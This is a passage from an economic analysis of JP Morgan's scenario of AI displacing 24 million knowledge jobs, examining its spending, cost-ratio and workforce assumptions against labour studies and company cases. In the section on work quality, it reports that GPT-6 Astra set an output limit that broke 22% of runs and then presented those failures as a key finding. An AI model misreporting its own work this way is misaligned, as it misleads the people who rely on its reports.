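Alternatively, JP Morgan may have started with the 24 million jobs, since the calculation works in both directions. It could have converted them into $1.2 trillion of spending, then added another $1.2 trillion for tools that help the remaining staff. The jobs figure and the 1.3% a year would then be assumptions, even though they look like results.

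The strategists more likely derived the job losses from the spending than the reverse, but neither the video nor the press accounts describe this step. The order of reasoning in the press accounts supports this view, as does the even split, because two separate estimates would be unlikely to come out equal. The phrase "inclusive of" fits the reverse slightly better, since it could mean that someone added displacement to a smaller total. The strategists may also have done some of each, for example by adjusting the spending until the implied job losses looked reasonable.

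Under any of these explanations, the jobs figure and the revenue estimate can't serve as evidence for each other. Anyone who argues that the data centres will pay off because AI will replace 24 million workers, or that 24 million jobs will go because businesses will spend $2.4 trillion a year, is using the same assumption twice. Support for either number has to come from elsewhere, such as company accounts that show what businesses are buying or hiring data that show which work they have stopped paying people to do.

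The revenue estimate also depends on displacement to reach break-even. Without the $1.2 trillion that replaces workers, potential spending by all customers falls from $3.6 trillion to $2.4 trillion, $500 billion short. If nothing else filled the gap, companies would have to spend at least that much on replacing workers, which at $50,000 per job means at least 10 million displaced jobs. With the rounded totals from the Outlook's page, the gap is $700 billion and the minimum is 14 million jobs.

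This assumes that a company that keeps its staff doesn't spend the same money on AI in some other way. Lowering the replacement share in the formula while leaving total spending at $2.4 trillion assumes the opposite, that every dollar no longer spent on replacing workers goes on tools for the workers who remain. If the money stayed in payrolls instead, halving the replacement spending would still cut the jobs figure to 12 million, but it would also cut potential spending by all customers to $3 trillion, barely above break-even. An investor counting on the bank's margin above break-even is therefore also counting on a good deal of displacement, unless new uses of AI bring in the money instead.

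## Whether half of that spending would replace workers

In the scenario, half of what businesses spend on AI pays for work they would otherwise hire people to do. This share measures spending, so it is a poor guide to what happens to most workers. The $1.2 trillion spent on replacing labour displaces 24 million jobs, about 6.5% of the inferred workforce of 370 million. The other $1.2 trillion is spent on AI for the roughly 346 million people who keep their jobs, or about $3,500 a year each.

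The share of AI spending that replaces workers can be much larger than the share of jobs replaced, because it takes far more AI to do a person's job than to help with it. A company with 100 employees might pay $50,000 a year for AI to do one of the jobs and about $500 a year for each of the other 99 employees to have an AI assistant. About half of its AI spending would then replace labour, although it would keep 99% of its staff.

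The strategists could therefore assume that half of the spending would replace workers and still think, as they do, that disruption within jobs is more likely than the loss of whole jobs. They may also doubt that the share will get that high.

### Where the one half comes from

None of the press accounts gives a reason for choosing one half. It looks like a round number, since a share measured from company budgets would be unlikely to come out at exactly one half, and the cost ratio is about one half too. Chase's earlier *How AI can boost productivity and jump start growth* also assumed that companies would automate half of the vulnerable jobs in the United States over 20 years. That was a share of jobs rather than of spending, so it doesn't support the new assumption, but it suggests that the bank's strategists choose one half when they have little evidence.

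When nobody knows the true share, one half is a neutral assumption only if AI spending has two possible uses, replacing people and helping them. Companies also buy AI for work that they never paid anyone to do. Splitting the money evenly among these three uses would give a replacement share of one third and lower the result from 24 million jobs to 16 million.

The best argument for a high share is that companies spend so much on labour. According to J.P. Morgan Private Bank, investors treat the pay of American knowledge workers as a $6 trillion market for AI. Investors who size the market this way hope AI companies will win money that now goes to employees. But $6 trillion is the most that sellers could compete for, and it doesn't show how buyers will use AI.

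JPMorgan is a large buyer of AI. In the 2025 letter from its chief operating officer, the bank told shareholders that reducing headcount was not the goal but would likely be the outcome in certain jobs. Any employer would prefer to say that it isn't aiming to cut staff, so the admission that some jobs will likely have fewer workers is probably more informative.

### One subscription, three uses

Suppose an insurer pays a single annual bill for an AI system and uses it in three ways:

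- **It does a whole job.** The system settles routine claims from start to finish, and the insurer doesn't replace an analyst who retires.
- **It does some of a person's tasks.** The remaining analysts use the system to summarise medical reports and draft letters, but they still decide the claims.
- **It does work that nobody did before.** The system reads every closed claim for signs of fraud. The insurer used to check one in fifty and would never have hired people to read the rest.

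The formula counts the retired analyst's job as displaced. It should exclude the fraud checks, however much they cost, because without AI the insurer would have left those claims unread. The drafting is harder to classify, because part of that spending replaces labour only if the insurer later hires fewer analysts.

The AI supplier's invoice doesn't list these uses separately, and the insurer itself may not know the split. It might buy the system for drafting and decide only a year later that it can manage with a smaller team. The share of spending that replaces workers is therefore hard to measure even inside one company, let alone across the world.

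At a company update, a JPMorganChase executive described 200 people whose controls work involves reading 50 or more pages each, comparing documents and asking the right questions. The bank built an AI tool for this work, has extended it to 3,000 people and has identified another 3,000 to 5,000 who could benefit. The tool clearly does some of their tasks, but whether the bank will need fewer workers depends on how much of their week the reading took and what they do with the time saved.

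### When 30% of the tasks becomes three jobs

If ten people each work 40 hours a week and AI takes over tasks that filled 30% of their time, it frees 120 of their 400 weekly hours, which is the working time of three people. The company could then do the same work with seven people, but only if several things are true.

An employer can cut three of the ten jobs only if it can divide the remaining 280 hours of work among seven people. This is easy if all ten workers sit in one office and do similar work. If each is the only administrator at a separate clinic, each has 12 free hours a week, but every clinic still needs an administrator.

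The AI's work must also need little checking. If the staff spend 40 hours a week correcting its output, the net saving is 80 hours and the company can do without two people rather than three.

Finally, the amount of work has to stay the same. If customers bring in more of it because the service has become cheaper or faster, the company may need everyone. With s as the share of hours that AI saves, c as the share that goes on checking and g as the growth in output, the number of people needed is:

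**people needed = 10 × (1 − s + c) × (1 + g)**

| Case | Hours of work left per week | People needed | Jobs displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output, work easy to share out, no checking | 280 | 7 | 3 |
| Same output, 40 hours of checking | 320 | 8 | 2 |
| Output up 25%, checking grows with it | 400 | 10 | 0 |
| Same output, ten people at ten separate sites | 280 | 10 | 0 |

If no checking were needed, output would have to rise by 43% to keep all ten people busy. Such growth does happen. J.P. Morgan Private Bank points to earlier innovations that let banks open far more branches, so they employed more people overall. But it is unlikely in a payroll department, because the workload there depends on how many employees the company has.

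A company with ten employees might buy AI that does the work of three. At the scenario's prices, the AI would cost $150,000 a year and the three employees $300,000. All of the AI spending replaces labour if the company cuts three jobs, but none of it does if the company keeps all ten employees. The replacement share can therefore be 100% at one company and zero at another, even if the AI does the same tasks at both.

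In the case where three of ten jobs go, AI does 30% of each job and managers divide the remaining work among seven people. The strategists' argument that AI can take on only a portion of each job is therefore a good reason to expect that few types of job will disappear completely, but a weaker reason to expect that companies will employ as many people to do them.

### Why the bank expects change within jobs

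The bank's strategists also expect companies to adopt AI gradually and unevenly, which would limit widespread displacement, according to Free Press Journal. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management argued in its August article that AI is best at repetitive, language-heavy tasks, such as routine writing, summaries and basic research, so people spend more of their time on judgment, clients and quality control. Employers may also expect more output from the same role, which is the table's third case.

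Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, similarly argues that AI is about to take over many of the tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

Another reason is reliability. J.P. Morgan Private Bank cites results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, but only 50% of the time on tasks that take 12 hours. A manager who gave it ten of the longer tasks could expect about five good results but wouldn't know which five, so a person would have to check all ten. This argument is weakening because AI companies have since released models that can handle longer tasks. It is a better reason to expect displacement to be delayed than to expect it not to happen.

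Writers on this subject often use "augmentation" to mean the opposite of replacement, but the asset manager Wellington defines it as using fewer workers and adding AI to maintain output. Wellington considers the benefits of AI in the labour market so far to be largely augmentation in this sense. Under the scenario's definition, that is displacement, and the money spent on it belongs in the half that replaces labour.

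### Unfilled roles and staff turnover

The strategists also expect companies to make much of the adjustment by leaving jobs unfilled. An employer who needs fewer people can avoid severance pay, legal risk and bad publicity by waiting for some workers to leave. In its August article, J.P. Morgan Wealth Management adds that companies may merge roles, so that one person with AI tools does what several people used to do, or meet demand with fewer hours per worker. It thinks the change may affect new graduates most, because employers have traditionally trained beginners on drafting, note-taking and basic analysis, which AI can now speed up.

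About 10% of JPMorgan's staff, or 25,000 to 30,000 people, leave each year, according to Zacks. Dimon has suggested that the bank could manage the move to AI largely through these departures, along with retraining, transfers and early retirement.

A company with 300,000 employees and the same 10% turnover would have 30,000 people leave each year. If it displaced jobs at the scenario's worldwide rate of 1.3% a year, it would need 3,900 fewer people each year, so it could hire 26,100 replacements and leave 13 of every 100 vacancies empty. After five years it would have about 19,500 fewer employees without having dismissed anyone. The strategists put the US rate at about 2% of payrolls a year if two-thirds of the losses fell there. At that rate, the company would leave one vacancy in five empty.

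This works smoothly only if people leave the jobs that AI can do. If AI removes the need for 60 of the 200 people in a department at the same company within a year, 10% turnover accounts for only 20 of them. The company then has to find other work for the remaining 40 or lay them off. The strategists' concern about displacement concentrated in particular occupations or regions also applies within companies.

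"We have displaced people from AI," Dimon said of JPMorgan in February, "and we offer them other jobs" (Fortune, 2026). This is better for the employees, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of displaced jobs. If a claims analyst moves into a compliance post that the bank would otherwise have filled from outside, the bank still employs one fewer person than it would have without AI.

Employers are also least able to cut jobs through turnover when they most want to cut costs, because fewer people quit in a recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation. If they do so again, several years of unfilled roles could be followed by many layoffs at once. Tasci gives a similar warning about the next recession,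 which is hard to reconcile with his wealth management colleagues' view that the adjustment could happen mostly without layoffs.

The two views are compatible if the economy keeps growing for the whole five years. If it doesn't, office workers may be less protected than they used to be. According to Fortune, Tasci pointed out in the note that they had escaped severe layoffs and jobless recoveries in earlier recessions. Tasci also wrote that, for the first time, people from non-routine cognitive occupations made up a larger share of the unemployed than people from non-routine manual ones. That may be partly because many more people now do non-routine cognitive work.

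Workers replaced by AI might also take longer to find another job. J.P. Morgan Private Bank has observed that people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession can expect to find another eventually, while those replaced by AI may need new skills first. Unemployment could then, in theory, jump and stay high for some time.

### What customers use AI for

Data on how people use AI come closest to measuring the replacement share directly. Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models into automation, in which the user hands over a task, and augmentation, in which the user and the model work on it together. A September 2025 report classed 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface as automation and 12% as augmentation. In the Claude app, which individuals use, automation was at 49% and augmentation at 47%. By November 2025, augmentation was again more common in the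 app, at 52% to 45%.

The 77% does not show that the bank's assumption of one half is too low. Companies use a programming interface to build AI into automatic processes, so a high figure is to be expected. Automation in Anthropic's sense also covers all three of the insurer's uses, including the fraud check, which runs without human help but replaces nobody. Anthropic's classification does not record whether a person who hands over a task goes home early, does something else or loses their job.

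The figures for the app could instead understate displacement. When an analyst works through a report with Claude, that use counts as augmentation, even if the report takes half as long and the department later shrinks.

The usage data show that businesses are willing to hand over complete tasks to AI, which is a precondition for the scenario. Determining whether they employ fewer people as a result requires data on jobs.

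### The payroll study and its critics

The 13% fall in young people's employment that the Miami Herald and other outlets have cited comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by their exposure to AI and followed employment in each age group from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to July 2025.

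Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and there was little sign of it where they mostly use AI for assistance. Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by employing fewer young people rather than paying them less.

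A relative fall of 13% can occur when fewer than 13% of the jobs are lost. If employment of young people rises by 10% in the least exposed occupations and falls by about 4% in the most exposed, the relative fall is 13%.

Interest rates also rose sharply after 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. Programmers are both highly exposed to AI and likely to work for such companies, so a slump in the technology industry could look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen got their 13% figure by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's employees equally. The pattern remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. This answers much of the objection, but a firm that is short of money may still stop recruiting junior analysts before junior cleaners,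 whether or not it uses AI.

Studies of the wider workforce have found much less. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of the internet. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They ruled out average effects on either of more than about 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

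These results are compatible with the payroll study, because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce and a fall in their employment can be too small to see in an average over all ages. If employers were leaving junior roles unfilled and keeping their existing staff, we would expect both patterns. But the 2025 Danish and American studies covered an early period, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now.

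### The studies of early 2026

In March 2026, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a measure of exposure to AI that accounts for what people use Claude for at work and gives more weight to automation than to assistance. Using the US government's monthly household survey, they found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. They did find that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant. This second finding is close to that of the payroll study and comes from different data, which makes both more believable. Anthropic sells AI, but its chief executive has warned of mass job losses, so it is unclear which result the company would have preferred.

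In a February 2026 article, J. Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reported that employment in computer systems design had fallen by about 5% since the autumn of 2022, while total US employment had grown. But average weekly wages in that industry had risen by almost 17%, compared with 7.5% nationwide. Wages should have suffered if AI were simply a cheaper substitute for all of these workers. Davis argues that AI can replace knowledge learned from books, which is most of what a beginner has, but makes experience more valuable. Part of the rise may also come from firms no longer hiring low-paid beginners, which raises the average wage even if nobody gets a raise.

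J.P. Morgan Wealth Management cites an analysis in which unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 0.77 percentage points between 2022 and early 2026, slightly less than the 0.85 points in the least exposed. This favours the sceptics, because it suggests that the labour market was weakening for everyone. However, American statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. The comparison therefore leaves out graduates who have never had a job, who are among the people unfilled roles would hurt most.

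### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 59,000 a year. In JP Morgan's scenario, AI would displace roughly 3 million jobs a year in the United States alone, about 50 times as many.

The count could be too high. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management notes that economists have questioned whether AI is always the true cause when companies cite it, since AI is a more flattering explanation than weak sales or overhiring during the pandemic. The count could also be too low, because other companies may prefer not to mention AI and because it leaves out unfilled roles.

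Even under the scenario's assumptions, AI would not yet displace 3 million jobs a year, because businesses are spending only a fraction of $2.4 trillion on it. If they spend $100 billion in 2026, half of that, at $50,000 per job, would displace one million jobs worldwide, or about 0.3% of knowledge workers. If two-thirds of those jobs were in the United States, the country would lose about 670,000, or some 0.4% of its payroll jobs.

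A gap that small, built up over several years and consisting largely of people who were never hired, would barely show in national employment figures. It would show mainly among young people in the most exposed occupations, which is roughly where Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found it. The evidence so far is compatible with the bank's replacement share of one half, which would mean 670,000 missing American jobs, and with much lower shares, such as 20%, which would mean 270,000. At 20%, the scenario would displace fewer than 10 million jobs.

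## Whether AI would cost half as much as an employee

The scenario's cost ratio of about one half means that $50,000 of AI a year does the work of a $100,000 employee. An employer has to pay for the model, for the software around it, for connecting it to the company's systems, and for people to check its work. The $50,000 looks far too high when compared only with the published prices of AI models, since a model can read a long document for a few cents.

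### What belongs on each side

The cost of an employee includes pay, payroll taxes, benefits, office space, equipment and a share of a manager's time. *Job destroyer?*, an April 2026 analysis from J.P. Morgan Private Bank, puts the cost of a white-collar worker with a $75,000 salary at roughly $50 an hour. Another calculation in the analysis implies a working year of about 2,080 hours, which would bring the yearly cost to $104,000, or 39% more than the salary. Because Jacob Manoukian worked on both this analysis and the Outlook, the similar figure is good evidence that the $100,000 inferred from the scenario is a full employment cost rather than a wage.

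The cost of AI includes model use, software, integration, checking and errors. Suppose an insurer considers replacing ten analysts with Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest large model. Each analyst costs $100,000 a year and settles 2,000 claims, about one an hour. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the model's price as $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $40 per million written. If the model goes over each file several times, reading 250,000 tokens and writing 12,500 in total, model use costs $2.50 per claim.

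An OpenAI test gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts designed tasks that would take a person four to seven hours, and other experts needed about an hour to grade each one. Grading therefore took between a seventh and a quarter as long as the work. If checking takes a fifth as long, a claim that takes an hour to handle would take 12 minutes to check.

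| Cost of AI | How it arises | Per analyst replaced, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | 2,000 claims at $2.50 | $5,000 |
| Software and support | yearly licence | $7,000 |
| Integration | $400,000 for ten analysts' work, spread over five years | $8,000 |
| Checking | 400 hours at $50 | $20,000 |
| Errors that checkers catch | people redo 100 claims, at an hour each | $5,000 |
| Errors that nobody catches | 20 wrong payments of $250 | $5,000 |
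| Total | | $50,000 |

These amounts are invented, except for the token prices and the checking time. They show how AI can cost half as much as an employee even when the model is cheap. Model use is a tenth of the total AI cost, so if its price fell by 90%, the ratio would drop from 50% to 45.5%. Halving the checking time would save more than twice as much.

Model use can also be expensive. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. If each claim cost that much, the insurer would spend about $53,000 a year on the model and $98,000 in total, so it would have no reason to switch. For a task that takes a person a whole day, $26.54 would be trivial. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, write in *Evaluating Recent Model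 Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2.

### Two cost ratios

The example raises a problem for the formula because only $20,000 of the $50,000 pays for AI, meaning models, software and integration. Another $25,000 is wages for the people who check and redo claims, and the remaining $5,000 is lost in wrong payments.

The insurer spends a total of $200,000 a year on AI for the ten analysts. It still needs 5,000 hours of human work a year, or two and a half people, so it displaces seven and a half jobs at about $27,000 of AI spending each. Converting AI spending into displaced jobs therefore requires a ratio of 27%, rather than the 50% that determines whether the switch is worthwhile. At 27%, the scenario's $1.2 trillion would displace 45 million jobs.

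Open Magazine describes the condition as the technology doing the work at about half the employees' cost. That could mean AI spending alone or the full cost, including pay for the people who check the AI's work. If the strategists meant AI spending alone, their arithmetic works, but employers would save less than half after paying the checkers. If they meant the full cost, some of it would go to the checkers' pay and not to the data centres as revenue.

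### The bank's 20-to-1 comparison

The April analysis directly compares the costs of labour and computing. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, can rent for $2.50 an hour, while the worker costs $50, or 20 times as much. The Miami Herald's *J.P. Morgan examines if AI is really after your paycheck* attributes the analysis to Manoukian and Justin Biemann, a global investment strategist at the bank, and dates it 21 April.

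The strategists argued that if AI could already replace knowledge workers at scale, the 20-to-1 price gap would have led employers to switch. They therefore treated the gap as a measure of AI's shortcomings, and calculated how many chips it would take if a GPU needed 20 hours to do one hour of human work. The Miami Herald calls the gap "a 20-to-1 cost advantage", which suggests that AI already does the work for a twentieth of the price, nearly the opposite of what the strategists concluded.

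At $2.50 an hour, 20 GPU hours cost $50, the same as the worker. At these prices, the cost ratio is 5% if a GPU takes one hour and 100% if it takes 20. If chips were the only cost, the Outlook's ratio of one half would mean that a GPU took 10 hours.

However, GPU rental prices are weak evidence of what the models can do. Employers may hold back from using AI because of legal risk or the difficulty of reorganising, both of which the strategists discuss. Rental prices also leave out the checking and integration costs included in the insurer's bill. AI running on one GPU could do considerably more than one-twentieth of a worker's work and still not be worth buying for many jobs.

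### Three constraints on replacing workers

Manoukian and Biemann expected three constraints to slow displacement. From least to most binding, they listed model capability, physical infrastructure, and resistance from regulators, organisations and the public.

The strategists argued that benchmarks of AI capability test only part of what a job requires. Knowledge workers act on vague instructions and use social intuition and knowledge of their institution to decide, for example, whether to apologise to a customer, fix the problem or pass it to a superior. The strategists also noted that AI is less reliable on longer tasks.

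JP Morgan estimated how many GPUs it would take to replace 10 million workers. GPUs can run day and night, so 2.4 million would be enough if each did an hour of human work in an hour. If that work took 20 hours, nearly 50 million would be needed. Based on Epoch AI's data, the bank expected the US frontier fleet to reach the equivalent of a little over 25 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028, or nearly 75 million for the large cloud companies and AI labs if chip sales kept growing exponentially.

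The table shows how long a GPU could take to do an hour of human work and still leave enough capacity to replace 10 million people. The bank says about a third of computing capacity currently goes to labour displacement.

| Fleet in 2028 | Whole fleet replaces workers | One-third replaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | a little over 10 hours | a little under 3.5 hours |
| 75 million | about 31 hours | about 10 hours |

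By the same method, the Outlook's 24 million jobs would require about 57 million GPUs if each hour of work took 10 hours of GPU time. That is more than twice the number in a third of the larger fleet, although companies would have until the early 2030s to build the rest.

The bank also described how hard it would be to build this much. It reported that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would cost over $100 billion, hold more than 5 million H100 equivalents and draw more power than Los Angeles. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips and had only just begun to expand. A grid connection took three to five years, and the backlog for on-site generators was six to seven years. Generator makers remembered the technology crash of the early 2000s and were likely to be cautious about adding factories.

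More recent estimates make computing look like a weaker constraint. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once on frontier models. Even the low figure exceeds the 24 million jobs in JP Morgan's scenario, though an agent is not a full worker and many agents would be doing other things. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so chip counts alone now understate how much work the chips can do.

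The third constraint is legal, organisational and political. The US Food and Drug Administration takes at least 12 to 24 months to approve an AI diagnostic tool. Lawyers must defend their advice and accountants must sign the accounts, so the strategists expected companies to use AI for "decision support rather than decision replacement". They also asked who would be liable if an AI agent gave a client poor investment advice. Many of the people most at risk are well paid, educated and politically active, and senators as different as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley were already campaigning on the issue.

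This constraint affects the cost ratio as well as the speed of change. If an accountant still has to sign, the employer still has to pay one, however cheap the model is.

The strategists also said that investors finance the data centres because they expect a return. If the damage to jobs and consumer spending outweighed the benefits, they said, the money for more construction would disappear.

The April analysis was meant to reassure investors and is hard to reconcile with the size of the Outlook's scenario. It says that earlier technologies displaced an average of 200,000 to 300,000 workers a year, and that 10 million over ten years would far outpace them. If two-thirds of the Outlook's displacement fell on the United States, the country would lose about 3 million jobs a year, or 16 million over five years. That total is within the range of 10 million to 25 million net losses that the April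 analysis associated with "likely a ravaged economy". The Outlook's figure doesn't subtract new jobs, which could offset much of the loss. Still, anyone who finds the three constraints persuasive has reason to think the scenario's pace is too fast.

### How good the work is

How much checking AI needs depends on how often its work is good enough to use. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on 11 tasks its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers graded the results by the standard they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely automate the task.

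*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who only skimmed the model's report could easily have believed that finding.

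A score of 65% doesn't mean AI saves 65% of the cost. Hong and her co-authors note that the models may be scoring their points on the easier parts. A person still has to find and fix each mistake, and if fixing a ten-hour task takes four hours, the cost ratio can't fall below 40% even if the model is free. If the fixes take longer than doing the task from scratch, the ratio is above 100%.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard. All this evidence comes from one research organisation with demanding standards, and an employer that processes routine forms would probably get more usable results.

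The savings could also come suddenly. Before publishing the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Someone has to check everything a model does while it is slightly below the required standard, but the employer can stop checking most of its work once it is reliably above. In the insurer's case, that would remove up to $20,000 of the $50,000, more than any likely fall in token prices could save.

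Mistakes are also becoming harder to spot. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the model almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but finds it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He writes that these gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. An employer might therefore need fewer but more experienced checkers, at higher pay.

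Uncaught mistakes cost money too. Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* cites a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab. In the previous month, 40% had received poor AI-made work that they or a colleague had to redo. The researchers put the lost productivity at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, or $900 per employee. That is about a quarter of the $3,500 a year that companies in the scenario spend on AI for each worker they keep.

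### Companies that replaced staff

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known company to change course. In early 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do all human jobs. By May he had told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost when organising its customer service, and that this had lowered quality (Fortune, 2025). The company began recruiting freelance customer-service agents.

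The reversal was only partial. Klarna kept its policy of not replacing other employees who left, and the chatbot still handled two-thirds of customer inquiries, according to CX Dive. Since the chatbot's launch, response times had improved by 82% and repeat problems had fallen by 25%. AI appears to have been much cheaper than people for most inquiries but worse value for the rest.

Because an average can hide that kind of difference, it is hard to tell from a worldwide average of one half how many jobs are worth automating. Suppose AI costs 10% as much as a person for the easiest third of inquiries, 30% for the middle third and 110% for the hardest. The average is 50%, so a company that automated everything would halve its costs. But it would save slightly more by keeping people for the hardest third, and its customers would probably be happier.

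C.H. Robinson, an American logistics company, looks more like a case of AI successfully replacing workers. J.P. Morgan Private Bank reports that the company's AI agents produce price quotes in 30 seconds, a task that used to take workers 15 minutes, and that its headcount has fallen around 10% a year since 2022. Three years at that rate would leave 73 of every 100 employees. However, the freight market also slumped after the pandemic, and headcount began to fall before AI agents were in wide use. The case shows how much labour a company can shed, but it can't confirm that AI would cost half as much as an employee, because the bank doesn't report what the agents cost.

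On its July 2026 earnings call, JPMorgan said it was advising workers to think twice about how they use AI, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026). A company would be unlikely to give that advice if using AI models cost it almost nothing.

### How fast prices are falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

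The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. One reader, Nils H. Lehr, commented that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall.

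This trend can't apply to the whole cost ratio. If the $50,000 fell 13-fold every year, AI would do the job for about 13 cents a year after five years. The costs of checking, integration and errors don't fall that fast, and companies keep moving to better models or using more computing per task. Quartz (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found AI agents use 1,000 times as many tokens for coding tasks as ordinary chat and code reasoning do. Prices falling 13-fold a year would take about two years and eight months to offset that difference.

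### Why cheaper AI gives a larger number

In the bank's formula, cheaper AI displaces more jobs if spending stays the same, because each dollar replaces more work. If the 20-to-1 comparison were taken at face value and AI cost one-twentieth as much as an employee, it would do a job for $5,000 a year. Spending of $1.2 trillion would then displace 240 million jobs, or about 65% of the implied workforce of 370 million.

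Nobody at the bank has suggested anything like this. The result is absurd because the calculation assumes that companies will spend $1.2 trillion whatever AI costs. Replacing the same 24 million workers at the lower price would cost only $120 billion. Spending and the cost ratio can't be set independently, since the price of AI affects how much of it companies buy.

Economists describe that response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is the elasticity and the scenario is the starting point, then:

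**jobs displaced = 24 million × (0.5 ÷ cost ratio)^e**

Multiplying the jobs by the new price per job gives the spending on replacement.

| Elasticity | Cost ratio of 25% | Cost ratio of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (companies replace no more workers) | 24 million jobs, $600 billion | 24 million jobs, $120 billion |
| 0.5 | 34 million jobs, $850 billion | 76 million jobs, $380 billion |
| 1 (spending stays the same) | 48 million jobs, $1.2 trillion | 240 million jobs, $1.2 trillion |

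Holding spending fixed means assuming an elasticity of one. If the elasticity is above one, spending rises as AI gets cheaper, but that can't continue indefinitely. At an elasticity of 1.5 and a cost ratio of 5%, the formula gives about 760 million displaced knowledge workers, twice the total number implied by the bank's figures.

So far, spending on AI has risen sharply as prices have fallen. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this is poor evidence of how an insurer that has already automated its claims would respond to a lower price, because the spending includes the cost of training new models and many customers are buying AI for the first time.

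Demand for AI to replace workers will probably be less elastic than demand for AI in general. A lower price makes it worthwhile to automate lower-paid jobs, but it doesn't remove the need for a signature or speed up regulatory approval. Some of the extra use would go to work that nobody does now. J.P. Morgan Private Bank notes that 92% of the legal needs of low-income households go unmet and that 40% of small businesses with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer. If AI made legal advice cheap enough for them, spending on AI would rise without displacing any lawyers, and law firms might even hire more people.

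Very cheap AI would weaken the bank's investment case. If AI cost $50,000 for each job it displaced, companies would have to displace at least 10 million jobs for the data centres to break even, and at $5,000 the number would rise to 100 million.

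## The workforce behind the percentages and the American share

JP Morgan's figures imply that the world has about 370 million knowledge workers and that each costs about $100,000 a year. Both numbers are hard to reconcile with other statistics. A workforce of 370 million leaves out many people who handle information for a living, and $100,000 is more than the bank's own figure for average knowledge-worker pay in the United States, where pay is among the highest in the world.

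### A wage bill of $39 trillion

The wage comparison in J.P. Morgan Private Bank's Outlook video implies that the world's knowledge workers earn about $39 trillion a year in total. According to the International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025), workers of all kinds received 52.4% of the world's gross domestic product (GDP) in 2024. World GDP was about $110 trillion that year at market exchange rates, so all labour income was about $58 trillion. On the bank's figures, knowledge workers would have earned two-thirds of that.

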